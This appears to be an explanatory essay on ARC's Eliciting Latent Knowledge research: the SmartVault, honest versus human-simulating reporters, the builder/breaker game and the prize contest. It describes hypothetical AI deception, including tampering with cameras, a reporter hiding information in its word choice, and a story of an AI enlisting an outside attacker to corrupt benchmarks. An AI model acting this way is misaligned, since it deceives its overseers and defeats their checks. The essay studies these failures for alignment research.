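# Does the worst-case method for eliciting latent knowledge avoid empirical bets?

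## The problem of getting a model to report what it knows

Eliciting latent knowledge (ELK) is the problem of training a model to answer questions truthfully according to what it knows, including where humans cannot check the answer. It is an open problem in AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems do what people intend. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), which describes the problem at length, was the first technical report of the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit whose stated mission is to align future machine learning systems with human interests. Paul Christiano, who heads ARC, previously led alignment work at OpenAI and ran the US government's AI Safety Institute. According to Patel (2026), in *Paul Christiano*, he recently joined OpenAI's board.

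ARC wants a solution that holds regardless of how a network works internally, and it drops a proposal once someone can describe a plausible case in which it fails. This standard is attractive because safety would no longer depend on guesses about what neural networks learn. It is less clear whether the research eliminates such guesses or moves them elsewhere, and judging that requires a detailed look at what ARC is trying to build.

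### The SmartVault

Christiano and his co-authors imagine a building, the SmartVault, full of sensors and actuators that guard a diamond. The owner can watch the room through a camera but cannot operate the actuators well enough to stop a skilled thief, so an AI system operates them instead. The core of the system is a predictor, which takes in the camera footage so far and a candidate sequence of actions, and predicts what the camera will show if the SmartVault takes those actions. People rate samples of predicted footage, developers train another model to predict the ratings, and a search procedure looks for actions whose footage should rate highly.

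The search selects for footage that looks good, and nothing in this loop refers to the diamond itself. A plan can produce such footage by keeping the diamond safe, or it can lose the diamond and still produce the footage, for example by swapping in a fake or tampering with the camera. People can follow some plans step by step, but a capable system will consider many that they cannot follow, and they can judge those only by the footage.

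An owner could add cameras, point them at one another, or send someone to look. Christiano and colleagues think these precautions are sensible but do not want to depend on them. Extra sensors may stop working against a sufficiently sophisticated plan, and Christiano and colleagues call any success "at best an empirical contingency". An inspector is just another sensor, since a plan could incapacitate the inspector and forge the report. It would also be odd for the owner to keep buying equipment to protect the diamond from the security system. Christiano and colleagues also do not expect everyone to avoid AI that acts on incomprehensible plans, because someone will have strong reasons to build such systems if they turn out to be very effective.

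The problem looks soluble because the predictor seems to have the missing information already. Suppose it correctly forecasts that the camera will go on showing a diamond after a thief has left with the real one. It could get one such forecast right by luck, but to be accurate across many complicated plans, its computation has to track the tampering somehow. This is roughly what "Eliciting Latent Knowledge" means when it says the model "knows" about events off camera. The paper doesn't formally define knowledge and uses cases meant to be clear-cut. The fact wanted from the model is also simple. Anyone who learns that the diamond is gone has enough reason to reject the plan, even without understanding how the theft worked.

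### Two reporters with the same score

The proposed remedy is a reporter, an added component that answers questions using the predictor's internal computation. In a neural network, it could be a second output head that shares the layers in which the predictor infers what is happening. The predictor with its reporter should use about as much computation as the predictor alone and forecast about as well. It should also be honest, meaning that it never gives an answer that it unambiguously knows to be worse than another.

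The obvious way to train a reporter is to have it learn from human answers. A weak AI operates the vault, so that people can tell what happened from the footage and the AI's actions. Occasionally it tries to tamper with the camera, but so clumsily that people always notice. People answer questions about these episodes, and developers train the reporter to match their answers. The developers hope the reporter will still answer truthfully when a stronger AI makes plans that people cannot follow. Training it directly on those harder episodes would not help, because people would often label them wrongly.

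To see what such training might produce, Christiano and colleagues work through a test case in which the AI and the human each reason with a Bayes net. A Bayes net is a diagram of variables, called nodes, with arrows showing which nodes depend directly on which others. It also includes the probabilities of each node's values, given the values of the nodes that point to it. Once someone fixes the values of some nodes, a calculation called inference gives probabilities for the rest.

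The predictor fixes the nodes for the early footage and the actions, then infers everything else, including the later footage. The human has a different net. They see the actions and all the footage, infer the remaining nodes, and answer a question by looking up the relevant nodes. *ARC's first technical report*, the Alignment Research Center's post announcing the work, describes the core difficulty as learning to map between an AI's model of the world and a human's, which here are the two nets.

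In the easiest cases the mapping is a short program. A human might have a single node for the diamond's location, with values such as "inside the SmartVault", "inside a robber's pack" and "out of the country". The predictor might instead have a node for every point in space that records what is there. The program searches these points for the diamond and checks which of the human's values its location falls under. A reporter that does this for each human concept is a direct translator, which is what ARC wants.

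Training might instead produce a human simulator. This reporter takes only the actions and the early and predicted footage from the predictor. It runs the human's inference on them and reports what a person would conclude. The simulator fills in the human's nodes with what the human *would* believe, whereas the translator fills them in with what the human *should* believe. The two reporters behave as follows when asked whether the diamond is in the room.

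| Episode | True answer | Human's answer from the footage | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training: no theft | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Training: theft in plain view | No | No | No | No |
| Later: theft behind undetectable tampering | No | Yes | No | Yes |

Training scores a reporter by its loss, which measures how far its answers differ from the human labels. The simulator gives the answer a person would give after seeing an episode's actions and footage, while the translator answers from everything the predictor has inferred about the episode. People chose simple training episodes so that their own conclusions would be correct. If the predictor also gets these episodes right, the two reporters give the same answer on every one. Any loss that compares answers with labels is therefore equal for both, and adding more episodes of the same kind doesn't change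 that.

Gradient descent, which adjusts a network's weights step by step to lower the loss, could still arrive at the translator. If so, it would be for some reason other than the labels, perhaps because the translator is simpler or faster to compute than other reporters. ARC has looked for penalties that would use such differences to favor the translator during training.

Assuming that the translator and the simulator have equal loss favors the translator. If a labeler makes a mistake, the simulator copies it and the translator does not, so the simulator gets the lower loss. "Eliciting Latent Knowledge" mostly sets labeling errors aside. Its reasons are that careful procedures might eliminate mistakes from a training set, that the problem is hard enough without labeling errors, and that a method able to find the translator robustly from clean labels would likely tolerate a few bad ones,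 though this last point is a hunch. The simplification would matter much more if someone claimed a solution, but it does little harm when the aim is to show that strategies fail, since a strategy that picks the simulator on perfect labels is unlikely to do better on flawed ones.

The direct translator also rests on an assumption. The authors concede in a footnote that they cannot say precisely what the translating functions should do, or even why to expect them to exist. Their intuition is that the predictor's net forecasts well because it corresponds somehow to reality, and so does the human's net, so it should be possible to translate between them by mapping from the predictor's net to the world and then from the world to the human's net. This is persuasive for a diamond and a grid of points, but much less so for a large network with concepts unlike ours. The authors reply that they can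 start work without a general answer, because to defeat a strategy they need only one case in which the right translation is clear and the strategy fails to find it.

### Why ARC asks for a worst-case solution

A practical engineer might say that a tie in theory proves little, and that we should train the reporter and see how it behaves. Most alignment techniques are similarly empirical. Christiano (2021) observes in *My research methodology* that they depend on what neural networks learn, how they generalize, and how they change as developers scale them up. He would rather have a method that works however those facts turn out.

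His main worry, which Cotra and Xu share in the ELK report, is that a strategy that works for human-level AI may fail soon afterwards, before anyone has time to develop another. Any method that relies on AI systems being unable to outsmart people carries this risk, because it can perform well until a system overtakes people in some key domain. There may also be few warning signs. In the SmartVault, the episodes that are easiest to test are the ones people can judge for themselves, and the two reporters agree on those.

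This standard also explains why the authors accept a test case as artificial as the Bayes net. They expect real networks to reason in a much messier way, but a predictor that did inference in a Bayes net is logically and physically possible, so a strategy meant to work in the worst case must work on it too. Simple cases also save time, since a researcher can reject an idea on paper much faster than by running an experiment.

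The Alignment Research Center acknowledges on its website that the worst-case method may completely miss strategies that exploit important structure in realistic models. If real networks reliably prefer translation to simulation, a researcher who refuses to rely on that preference will reject a method that works.

### Bets, conjectures and gambles

Even if ARC's research avoids guesses about neural networks, it still relies on several unproved assumptions. The consequences of being wrong differ from one assumption to another.

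A method makes an *empirical bet* when it relies on an unestablished claim about what trained models learn, how they generalize or what they cost. One example is training a reporter on easy questions and trusting it on hard ones. Christiano and colleagues find it plausible at first sight that this would work, because the predictor already understands the situation and the most natural way for the reporter to answer may be to translate that understanding. But the training results would look the same if it didn't work, and the owner would find out only after relying on the reporter, if at all. Experiments can test such a bet, though results on today's models are evidence about larger ones only if the larger ones generalize in the same way.

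Empirical bets can also fail together. *Returning to ARC* (Christiano, 2026) describes current work on shaping generalization as a promising but very correlated set of bets. Very capable models might come to pursue whatever behavior training rewards, regardless of how developers set up the details, and then none of these approaches would work.

A method can depend on data without making a bet in this sense. In *My research methodology*, Christiano expects most alignment schemes to depend on some quantities that have to be found by experiment, such as how much more an aligned model costs to train than an unaligned one. He would be thrilled to have a scheme that depended on a few clearly defined numbers that people could measure and plot against model size. Relying on such a number becomes a bet when someone extrapolates it beyond the measured range.

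A *mathematical conjecture* is an unproved claim about all computations of some kind, and its truth does not depend on what training produces. The Alignment Research Center's *A computational no-coincidence principle* proposes one about reversible circuits, which are arrangements of logic gates that never send two different inputs to the same output. The conjecture concerns circuits with a certain property that would be extremely unlikely by chance. Roughly, it states that some fast checking program will accept every such circuit when given the right, reasonably short string of advice, but will reject 99% of random circuits whatever the advice. Mathematicians can look for a refutation, or for a checking program that seems to work, without training a network, and a refutation would still hold for the next generation of models. ARC writes that it would want to know of a refutation and might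 then change its research direction. The conjecture could also be true but useless, because the existence of a short explanation does not mean that anyone can find it.

Searching for a solution is a *research gamble*, because one may not exist or researchers may not find it. If they fail, they have lost their effort, but nobody has trusted an unsafe system. Christiano wrote in 2021 that he saw a 25–50% chance of finding an alignment strategy with no plausible failure story, and that he was "very excited to gamble on" it. For ELK, the 2021 report gives his odds as perhaps 50% that a worst-case solution is possible, and 25% that major progress would come within a year. By 2026 he gave ARC about a 10% chance of reaching its most ambitious goals before broadly superhuman AI makes its researchers' labor obsolete.

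A one-in-ten chance of a discovery can justify gambling years of work on research, but a reporter with a one-in-ten chance of being honest is a bad bet because it is useless to the owner of the diamond. Researchers can judge a gamble by whether results arrive, and Christiano thinks that if ARC is going to fail, there is a significant probability that it will find out within 6–12 months. A failed gamble still uses up scarce time that the same people could have spent on something else.

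ARC's own vocabulary does not match these distinctions. In *Returning to ARC*, Christiano writes that the current plan rests primarily on "two big bets": that all computational phenomena have good explanations, and that it is tractable to find good explanations for the behavior of neural networks. The first looks like a loosely worded mathematical conjecture. The second is harder to classify. If it is false, ARC may simply end up with nothing, as in a gamble. But Christiano also describes it as a hypothesis about how the difficulty of explaining a behavior grows compared with the difficulty of finding it by training, which sounds much like an empirical claim about trained networks.

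## How a proposal is tested against failure stories

Before ARC adopted its current plan, it worked on ELK more directly. Christiano and colleagues describe the search for a solution as a game between a builder, who proposes a training strategy, and a breaker, who explains how it could fail. Christiano alternates between the two roles in his own work.

### The rules of the game

A round has five steps:

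1. The builder proposes a training strategy.
2. The breaker proposes a test case in which the strategy might fail. It specifies how the predictor works and how the human answers questions.
3. The builder describes the reporter that training should produce in that case.
4. The breaker describes a bad reporter that training might produce instead.
5. The builder can argue that the breaker's scenario is implausible.

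The example of the two Bayes nets was one such round. The builder proposed training on easy questions and hoped to get the direct translator, and the breaker replied that training might produce the human simulator instead. In the last step, the builder can ask for more detail, look for contradictions in the story, or argue that training would find the good reporter. If that works, the breaker has to come up with another test case. Otherwise the builder needs a new strategy.

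To win, the breaker has to show that the model understands the question, that its answer is unambiguously wrong, and that it knows the answer is wrong. A wrong answer alone is not enough, because an honest reporter can still pass on the predictor's mistakes. The model understands the question well enough if it can predict how people would answer almost any hypothetical question about what the words mean. The wrong answer should concern something concrete that people easily grasp, and the situation should be a central example of, say, tampering, not a borderline one. The evidence that the model knows its answer is wrong is strongest when it correctly predicts the visible effects of an event but denies that the event happened.

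Suppose the predictor forecasts that the camera will show a diamond because the plan replaces the real one with a convincing fake. If the predictor can also predict how people use words like "diamond" and "still in the room", a reporter that says the diamond is still there has clearly failed. An appendix to the ELK report adds a causal criterion. Some feature of the predictor's computation should reliably track where the diamond is, and this tracking should partly explain why the forecasts are good.

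Christiano and colleagues admit that they don't know how to test for these things in an arbitrary model. The breaker doesn't need such a test, because the breaker decides how the predictor in the test case works and can stipulate that it tracks the diamond. Someone who wanted to certify that a real reporter was honest couldn't stipulate how the predictor works. The criteria are therefore enough to reject a strategy but not to approve one.

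Most rounds are informal. The builder usually starts with a broad idea, such as labeling only the episodes that people are confident about, and the breaker tries to defeat every strategy of that kind at once. The builder adds details only if the breaker has trouble doing so. Both sides leave things vague, as a mathematician does in an informal proof, expecting that they could fill in the gaps if asked. If they tried and couldn't, they would take it as a sign that they had trusted their intuitions too much.

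### Three ways to get better labels

Training on easy questions fails because a reporter can answer them all correctly by imitating an observer's judgments. The natural fix is to find correct labels for episodes that would fool an observer.

One proposal is to have a trusted person operate the SmartVault, try to fool observers, and then label the episode. Suppose the camera has a hundred software vulnerabilities that a person could find. The operator thinks of vulnerabilities 7, 9 and 42 and exploits number 9. An observer thinks of numbers 12, 17 and 90, sees no sign of them, and concludes that nobody tampered with the camera. A reporter that copies the observer's reasoning disagrees with the label, while the direct translator agrees with it as long as the predictor has noticed the tampering.

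The breaker responds with a reporter that uses the human's Bayes net but reasons with it better than any observer does. It checks for all hundred vulnerabilities and so catches number 9. Perfect inference in such a net would take too much computation, so Christiano and colleagues settle for a reporter that does the best inference it can. This reporter still makes some mistakes, but only on episodes where the predictor has also missed the tampering. The translator is wrong on those episodes too, so it no longer fits the labels better. The two reporters give different answers later, when the vault's AI finds an attack that depends on something missing from the human net. The attack might corrupt a computer's memory by exploiting a fact about transistors, under conditions that look harmless to people who don't know the physics. The translator would report this, but the breaker's reporter would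 not.

If people lack the necessary concepts, AI might help them acquire them. Christiano and colleagues use "doing science" for everything people do to improve their picture of the world, from reading books to running experiments, and the proposal is to automate much of it. The AI assistants could themselves be untrustworthy. Techniques such as debate, iterated amplification and recursive reward modeling try to prevent this by training AI only on tasks that people can break down into subtasks small enough for a person to evaluate directly. Nobody has fully specified these techniques, but the ELK report lets the builder assume they work. An operator with honest and capable assistants could then tamper in ways that depend on new discoveries, and a reporter that used the old human net would get those episodes wrong.

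The counterexample is that gradient descent may be a more efficient way to learn than science. Gradient descent found the predictor's net because it explained the training data well, whereas science changes the human net only in ways that people understand, so there is no particular reason to expect both to reach the same knowledge with the same effort. A future version of AlphaFold, the system that predicts how proteins fold, might take far fewer resources to train than a model that can explain *why* a protein folds as it does. In *My research methodology*, Christiano suggests that dividing the work among assistants might not help, because the search that produced the predictor may be far more complex than anything an assistant can do when it runs, with too many intermediate results to store in the assistant's weights. A bad reporter could then reason with the best net that science can reach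 with the available resources and still miss what the predictor knows.

This story depends on ARC's limit on computation. The builder loses this round because understanding everything the predictor knows might take much more computation than training the predictor did. Without that limit, the breaker would need a different story.

Ofer, commenting on *My research methodology*, offers a failure story that applies to any scheme with AI helpers. There may be no model that is useful enough to help with safety and also simple enough that people can either rule out serious misalignment or detect it without using other helpers. Ofer compares this to evolution from the first mammals to humans, which apparently never produced a creature that met both conditions. Developers would then have to train a dangerous helper before they had another that could check it. ARC's own counterexample doesn't depend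 on this possibility, because it applies even when the helpers are honest. A builder who resolved ARC's counterexample would still need to address Ofer's objection.

Imitative generalization tries to give people the benefit of gradient descent. Researchers train a model to predict what forecasts a person with AI assistance would make after adopting a given change to their Bayes net. They then search the possible changes for the one that produces the best forecasts. If the search uses about as much computation as it took to train the predictor, people should end up with the best net that this budget allows, which they could use to operate the vault and label the results.

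The builder hopes that the search will add something about transistors, for example, and leave nodes like "diamond" and "robber" as they were. But the net that forecasts best may not contain those nodes. A person who adopted it could predict the footage very well and still not know how to tell whether the diamond is in the room.

Christiano and colleagues don't think this makes the problem hopeless. They compare it to being given the code of a simulation of our universe, along with a program that turns its state into a video of us walking around and talking. It might have taken civilization tens of thousands of years to discover the rules in that code. With the code running in front of them, people might match its variables to everyday objects in a few years, and the right match might be obvious once someone found it. But Christiano and colleagues lack a procedure for recognizing the right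 match in whatever net they are given. If they only search for a match that fits human labels, they may get the human simulator again. They call this problem *ontology identification* and were very uncertain whether it made up 50% or 5% of the remaining difficulty of ELK.

Operator labels and AI assistance fail for much the same reason. However good the labeling process is, a reporter can answer with its best estimate of what the process would conclude, and it will mislead people wherever the predictor has information that the process could not have uncovered. Imitative generalization might close this gap, but people could lose the concepts they need to write the labels. The ELK report concludes that, in addition to better data, training needs a regularizer, a penalty that favors the translator.

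### Rejecting a strategy and accepting one

The breaker doesn't have to predict how real networks will behave to offer any of these counterexamples. For example, the breaker doesn't need to show that the best forecasting network would have no node for diamonds, and nobody has shown this.

The builder has the much harder task of finding a strategy that is safe in every plausible story. One plausible story in which the strategy is unsafe is enough to reject it. Showing that it is safe in many stories doesn't settle the question unless those are all the plausible stories.

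A commenter on *My research methodology* points out that computer scientists have a family of techniques with this structure, which they use for writing and checking programs. The procedure keeps a list of counterexamples, which is empty at first:

1. Pick a candidate *x*.
2. Look for a *y* that defeats it. If there is none, stop, because *x* is the answer.
3. Otherwise add *y* to the list, find a new *x* that is safe in every case on the list, and go back to step 2.

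This loop is efficient because no single step has to handle both parts of "there is an *x* such that for every *y*". ARC's game uses the same loop but has a weaker stopping rule, because ARC's researchers can only observe that they haven't thought of a counterexample, while a solver in the computer science version can often prove that none exists.

Another commenter objects that alignment requires a claim about all plausible stories. Establishing that claim would probably require understanding how the algorithm behaves, which is the slow work that thinking up individual stories was supposed to avoid. Christiano replies that the difference between "there is no failure story" and "we can't think of one" won't matter until someone has an algorithm that survives, which felt a long way off in 2021. Researchers would then look for a reason why there *can't* be a failure story, which might give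 them a strong argument for safety. If it didn't, they would keep looking for both a failure story and a reason there can't be one, and give more priority to applied work.

I think this is a good answer about how to run the search, but the objection still applies to anyone who wants to deploy the result.

 

Christiano doesn't expect a proof of safety. He writes that the best outcome would be some convincing arguments plus "some years of trying-and-failing to find a plausible failure story". Experiments could still reveal failures that nobody anticipated. Even if theorists found a really good algorithm on paper, he would expect the applied work to be orders of magnitude more than the theoretical work.

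The value of those years of failed attempts would depend on how reliably people notice failures that exist. Christiano's experience with iterated amplification is some evidence on this. Rohin Shah, another commenter on *My research methodology*, recalls an early objection that the technique would struggle to translate between two languages if the people involved knew only one of them. Christiano remembers discussing the translation example at a workshop in about 2016, but until mid-2017 he still thought that something like iterated amplification might work without too many big changes. By early 2018 he thought that it needed more fundamental ingredients. He had moved to applied work in the meantime, and the technique had too many possibly broken parts for him to give each one the attention it deserved. He also says that he could probably always have told some story about how the technique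 might fail, so it had never passed the test. Still, he took more than a year to appreciate a difficulty that he already had an example of, which suggests that a year or two without a convincing failure story would be fairly weak evidence of safety.

Wrongly accepting a strategy is also worse than wrongly rejecting one. If ARC rejects a strategy because of a failure story that turns out to be incoherent, it loses research time and a strategy that might have worked. If the breaker overlooks a story, someone may deploy an unsafe system. Accepting a strategy because nobody can break it is close to an empirical bet, because whoever deploys it relies either on the researchers having thought of every plausible failure or on training not producing the ones they missed.

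### The comparison with cryptography

Christiano cites early cryptography as a precedent for his method. Researchers began by telling stories about how someone might learn something about a secret, and only gradually arrived at formal definitions of security. In the comments on *My research methodology*, Wei Dai, whom this analogy made much more pessimistic, asks why it doesn't do the same to Christiano. The worry is that attackers have broken systems with security proofs, because the proofs left out something that mattered in practice. If this happens even with exact definitions, an informal search for failure stories looks less reliable still.

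Christiano answers that he isn't sure, and he might become more pessimistic if he worked through concrete cases where people's analyses were wrong in subtle and surprising ways. In his experience, though, theorists can usually describe hypothetical attacks on a practical system without much trouble, and the attacks remain possible because people don't give security much priority. He expects this was true of the systems in an article Dai had linked, at least if anyone had examined them formally. He also doubts that security is a close analogy for alignment, which seems to him more about not creating an adversary in the first place, and he doesn't know whether that problem works the same way.

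Christiano proposes a test using SSH, a protocol for logging in to other computers securely. One could compare the theoretical model in a paper on SSH's security with a modern implementation, and ask whether the proof has a material weakness. If it does, someone may already know about it, an interested layperson may be able to find it with moderate effort, or an expert may need a lot of work to find it. He guesses that the weakness is already known or that a layperson could find it.

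If he is right, most failures in cryptographic proofs come from gaps that people could have seen, and a method that rejects a proposal for any such gap would do better than the history of cryptography suggests. But this was a guess after a quick skim of the paper. It also concerns programs that people wrote and can read, whereas a breaker in ARC's game has to anticipate what a training process might produce.

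Dai also asks what else Christiano would want before a system became potentially superintelligent. Christiano lists proofs of whichever key properties can be proved, and an analysis of how the system could fail if important claims were wrong. He would test the system on inputs chosen to make it fail. He would also change the training procedure in ways that seem as harmful as possible but should be fine if the safety argument is right, and then evaluate the result. This could reveal a flaw in the argument that nobody had found by analyzing it.

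### The 2021 forecasts and the prize contest

Christiano's 25–50% forecast was for finding a strategy that looks like it works, so the chance of finding one that is actually safe would be somewhat lower. In *My research methodology* he attributes his optimism largely to a "soup of optimistic intuitions". One is that people in mathematics and theoretical computer science surprisingly often either solve a problem or come to understand why they can't. He concedes that alignment differs from most problems in those fields because it is stated so imprecisely, and he calls feasibility one of his biggest concerns about the method. He also saw perhaps a 50% chance that no big theoretical insights were coming and that only empirical work would matter.

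The 50% and 25% odds for ELK were also Christiano's own, and his co-authors had different views. As a group, Christiano and his colleagues were optimistic that they would make significant progress by the end of 2022, either toward a solution or toward a clear sense of why the problem is hard. They had first thought the core difficulty was finding any loss function that favors the translator over the simulator. By the time they published, several of their ideas seemed to handle the simplest version of that problem, and they were no longer sure there was a fundamental difficulty.

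In early 2022, the Alignment Research Center (ARC) announced a public contest in *Prizes for ELK proposals*, which explained that ARC could describe a counterexample to every training strategy it had thought of. In the first round, judges evaluated 30 proposals from 25 people and awarded $70,000 to eight of them, according to ARC's *ELK First Round Contest Winners*. ARC's *ELK prize results* reports a final count of 197 proposals, with 32 prizes of $5,000 to $20,000 and 24 honorable mentions of $1,000, for a total of $274,000.

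The Alignment Research Center (ARC) gave prizes to ELK proposals that it thought dealt with all the counterexamples it had listed so far, and then described new counterexamples to them. The most popular winning idea was to reward a reporter if its answers help another AI with some task, such as guessing the predictor's internal state. A translator's answers should be useful for this because they carry information that the simulator ignores. However, a reporter could also encode extra information for the other AI in its choice of words. Some entrants blocked this by allowing only a few possible answers and checking that the answers were consistent with one another. ARC replied that a reporter could still encode information in facts that people can't check, such as what is happening on the dark side of the moon. ARC considered this a substantive additional pessimistic assumption about the world,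 so it gave these entries prizes and gave honorable mentions to entries that failed because of the word-choice problem.

Sam Marks won a prize for proposing that the reporter should be continuous. A robber might commit a series of thefts, each time putting a screen in front of the camera. This takes one second the first time, half a second the next, and so on, until the screen goes up between two frames on the tenth attempt. The room has hardly changed since the ninth attempt, so the translator gives nearly the same answers, but the simulator switches from reporting a theft to reporting that all is well. Training could penalize such jumps. The counterexample is a predictor that stores its picture of the world as a set of sentences. Adding the word "not" barely changes its internal state but greatly changes what that state represents, so the translator's answers would jump too.

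Every ELK strategy that people have tried fails in some story, but the stories differ from strategy to strategy, so they don't show that ELK is impossible. An impossibility result would need a single story in which *every* strategy fails. Christiano would count a convincing case of this kind as a success for his method too, but in 2021 he and his co-authors did not think that anyone had found one.

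The contest is also a limited test. It lasted about six weeks, and *Consider trying the ELK contest (I am)*, a post encouraging people to enter, explains that it existed mostly to find potential researchers for the Alignment Research Center (ARC) to hire. ARC was surprised by how similar the proposals were, and found that most explored approaches it had already considered. ARC may have covered most of the natural ideas. Entrants may also have thought along the same lines because they had just read the same long report, with its list of strategies.

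The Alignment Research Center (ARC) has not announced a worst-case solution since then. In October 2024, *A bird's eye view of ARC's research* described most of the approaches in the ELK report as alternatives "that we are no longer pursuing". ARC's newest blog posts are about estimating a network's behavior from its weights. In *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, an ARC researcher explains that ARC hopes to estimate how often a model would behave catastrophically and then train the model to lower that estimate. The part of this agenda that most resembles the SmartVault problem is a tool for detecting when an output looks good for the wrong reasons. ARC has mostly set this tool aside for now, and the researcher cannot "even begin to articulate" how it would work.

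After five years, ARC has neither a strategy that survives the game nor a single hard case that defeats every strategy. This should somewhat lower confidence in Christiano's 50% estimate, but it can't refute the claim that a solution is possible. His forecast of major progress within a year is harder to score, because ARC changed its approach substantially and it is debatable whether that counts. In *Returning to ARC*, he presents the new approach as the most promising single backup plan in case existing methods break down before broadly superhuman AI arrives. He puts the chance of such a breakdown at 20–30%.

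## Which failure stories count, and the assumptions behind that choice

The breaker decides how the predictor in a test case works, so the outcome of the game depends on what the breaker is allowed to make up. In the comments on *My research methodology*, Christiano writes that he treats a story as "basically plausible until proven implausible". He accepts a story if he sees no contradiction between it and what he knows about the world, even if he can't say how likely it is.

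This rule puts the burden of proof on the builder. One of the breaker's counterexamples assumes that gradient descent can learn things that science couldn't learn on the same budget. Christiano and colleagues would let the builder reply that groups of people doing science can learn anything gradient descent can, and a good argument for this would undermine the counterexample. But each time the builder asks whether people could learn some feature of the world by a given method, the breaker could say "no". Christiano and colleagues don't see how the builder would show that such a breaker was being inconsistent.

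Christiano tests a failure story by adding concrete details. In one of his examples, an AI trained on people's ratings of predicted video secretly gathers resources and uses them to fake what the cameras show. He asks how the AI could fool people, and suggests that it might set up configuration files with security holes that nobody recognizes, then send an innocent-looking email that enlists an outside attacker. He also asks why this would earn a high rating, and suggests that perhaps the AI's job was to design a computing cluster, and the attacker can corrupt the benchmarks that measure the cluster's performance. Such details can expose a contradiction, or a strange implication that researchers may want to rule out by assumption.

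Nobody can finish this process, because a complete story would specify every parameter of the model. Christiano instead adds detail a limited number of times and then judges whether the story is plausible. Rohin Shah doubts that he could make the same judgments himself. He offers a story that seems to apply to every algorithm, in which developers overlook some circumstance and the model learns a heuristic that works in every circumstance they considered but fails in the overlooked one. Christiano replies that he starts from roughly the same place, but then asks why this particular heuristic and circumstance would lead the model to kill people. This requirement rules out empty stories, but it makes plausibility depend partly on one researcher's sense of when a story has enough detail.

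### The low-level physics story

Christiano's own example of a story that broke and was then mended concerns imitative generalization, the search for a picture of the world that lets people forecast well. The search favors a model *z* that people find plausible and that predicts the data *D*. Roughly, it maximizes

log P(*z*) + log P(*D* | *z*).

Suppose the AI's model represents the world as atoms, and predicts what people will do by simulating the atoms they are made of. The video it has to predict is stored as bits on a computer, and those bits are easy to read off the simulated atoms. People who adopt this model can predict the video, but the model includes nothing about which atoms make up a diamond.

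Suppose we add a statement *h* that supplies this information. P(*z* and *h*) can't be higher than P(*z*), so the first term stays the same or falls. The atoms already predicted the video, so the second term doesn't change. Adding *h* therefore never improves the score and usually lowers it.

Christiano found that this story was impossible, because the computer running the simulation is part of the world it has to simulate, and it can't simulate itself in full physical detail. However, the AI could model some of the world in a rough, high-level way and still use a model that is lower-level than people are used to, or one that is simpler but alien. The scoring argument still works, because it only requires a model that predicts the video without using human concepts. Christiano decided that this version of the story could probably happen, and returned to improving or replacing imitative generalization.

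Christiano rejects an algorithm if it is either badly misaligned or uncompetitive, so the story counts against imitative generalization even if nobody is fooled. One commenter doesn't see how the story ends in disaster, since people would presumably notice that they couldn't predict anything they cared about and could tell the AI to search again. But another search using the same score would favor the same kind of model, and people who refused to use that model would lose its predictions, which would make the algorithm uncompetitive.

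The repair also made the story less specific and so harder to refute. A fact about computation ruled out the simulation of every atom, but it is hard to think of a fact that would rule out a model that is merely alien. The same difficulty affects the mismatches between human and AI concepts that worry ARC most, the "messy" ones in which a network's concepts don't resemble anything that people would call an abstraction. Christiano and colleagues find deep disagreements about physics useful as examples, but they don't think such disagreements are very likely. They find messy mismatches easier to illustrate with existing language models than with a story, because researchers recognize some of the structures inside those models but fail to recognize many others. They also consider it plausible that the models mostly use human concepts. Research on real networks could therefore make this story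 more or less credible, even though the rules don't require the breaker to wait for that research.

### How improbable a story may be

A commenter on *My research methodology* lists five standards that a developer might apply to an alignment scheme:

1. **Naive:** someone can tell a story about how the scheme works.
2. **Typical-case:** people have tried hard to think of failures, and failure doesn't seem to be the most likely outcome.
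3. **Worst-case:** people have tried hard and can't think of a plausible failure.
4. **Ordinary paranoia:** they can't think of a failure that is logically and physically possible.
5. **Security mindset:** they can also write out an argument for safety whose premises are concrete and very likely to be true.

The commenter thinks Christiano is using the worst-case standard, but notes that the standard depends on what "plausible" means. If the word is read loosely, the standard becomes ordinary paranoia, and if it is read strictly, typical-case alignment. Christiano answers that he doesn't think of worst-case alignment and ordinary paranoia as very different, and sees no need for a firm line between them. He is fine with the most plausible remaining failure becoming less plausible as research goes on. He sees the security mindset as a more distant stopping point, and expects experiments to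 replace much of the theory before research gets that far.

The ELK report's approach is close to ordinary paranoia. Christiano and colleagues write that a strategy must not fail if the predictor uses a Bayes net, "regardless of how likely that is". *Builder/Breaker for Deconfusion* also describes the rule as allowing any counterexample, however improbable. ARC was a little more lenient in its prize contest, where it rewarded some proposals that it could defeat only by making an extra pessimistic assumption.

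No learning algorithm can predict well in every logically possible world, but that doesn't show that a standard this loose makes the problem impossible. An honest reporter only has to pass on the predictor's conclusions, mistakes included, so it may still succeed in a world where every predictor does badly.

The choice of standard also determines how much the method relies on guesses about neural networks. The typical-case standard requires a developer to estimate which failures are likely, based on a view about what networks learn, while ordinary paranoia requires no such estimate. Under a standard between the two, a developer who dismisses a possible failure as too far-fetched is making a small empirical bet that training won't produce it.

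### Different reasons for assuming the worst

A failure story may be far-fetched, and whether that matters depends on why the breaker told it. In *Worst-case thinking in AI alignment*, Buck Shlegeris (2021) distinguishes several reasons for assuming the worst and argues that people often confuse them.

One is that something is optimizing against you, which is roughly true of the search for plans in the SmartVault. Even if only one plan in a million tampers with the camera, a thorough search will pick that plan every time if its footage looks better than any other plan's.

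Gradient descent is different because it doesn't specifically search for a dishonest model. Shlegeris points out that bad models matter only in proportion to how often training would produce them. If half of the policies that training might find were aligned, there would be a 50% chance of getting an aligned one. So when the breaker describes a human simulator that fits the labels, this shows that a bad reporter exists, but not that training is likely to find it.

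ARC's strictness about reporters needs another reason. The best fit on Shlegeris's list is the wish to solve a problem as generally as possible. The inventors of public-key cryptography asked how two people could communicate privately if an eavesdropper read every message. They didn't think this was the usual situation, but a method that works against such an eavesdropper also works in easier cases. A researcher with this motive can agree that a failure story is unlikely and still want a strategy that handles it.

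People may also focus on bad scenarios because that is where their work makes the most difference. Suppose the chance of success *p* is a logistic function of progress minus difficulty:

*p* = 1 / (1 + e^−(progress − difficulty)).

A small amount of progress then raises *p* at a rate of *p*(1 − *p*), which is 0.25 when *p* is 50% but only about 0.01 when *p* is 1% or 99%. Someone who expects things to go well should therefore concentrate on scenarios that are worse than they expect. Christiano seems to be in this position. He tells a more pessimistic commenter on *My research methodology* that "winging it" is much more likely to work for long enough than the commenter thinks. The calculation leaves out how tractable each scenario is and how many other people are working on it.

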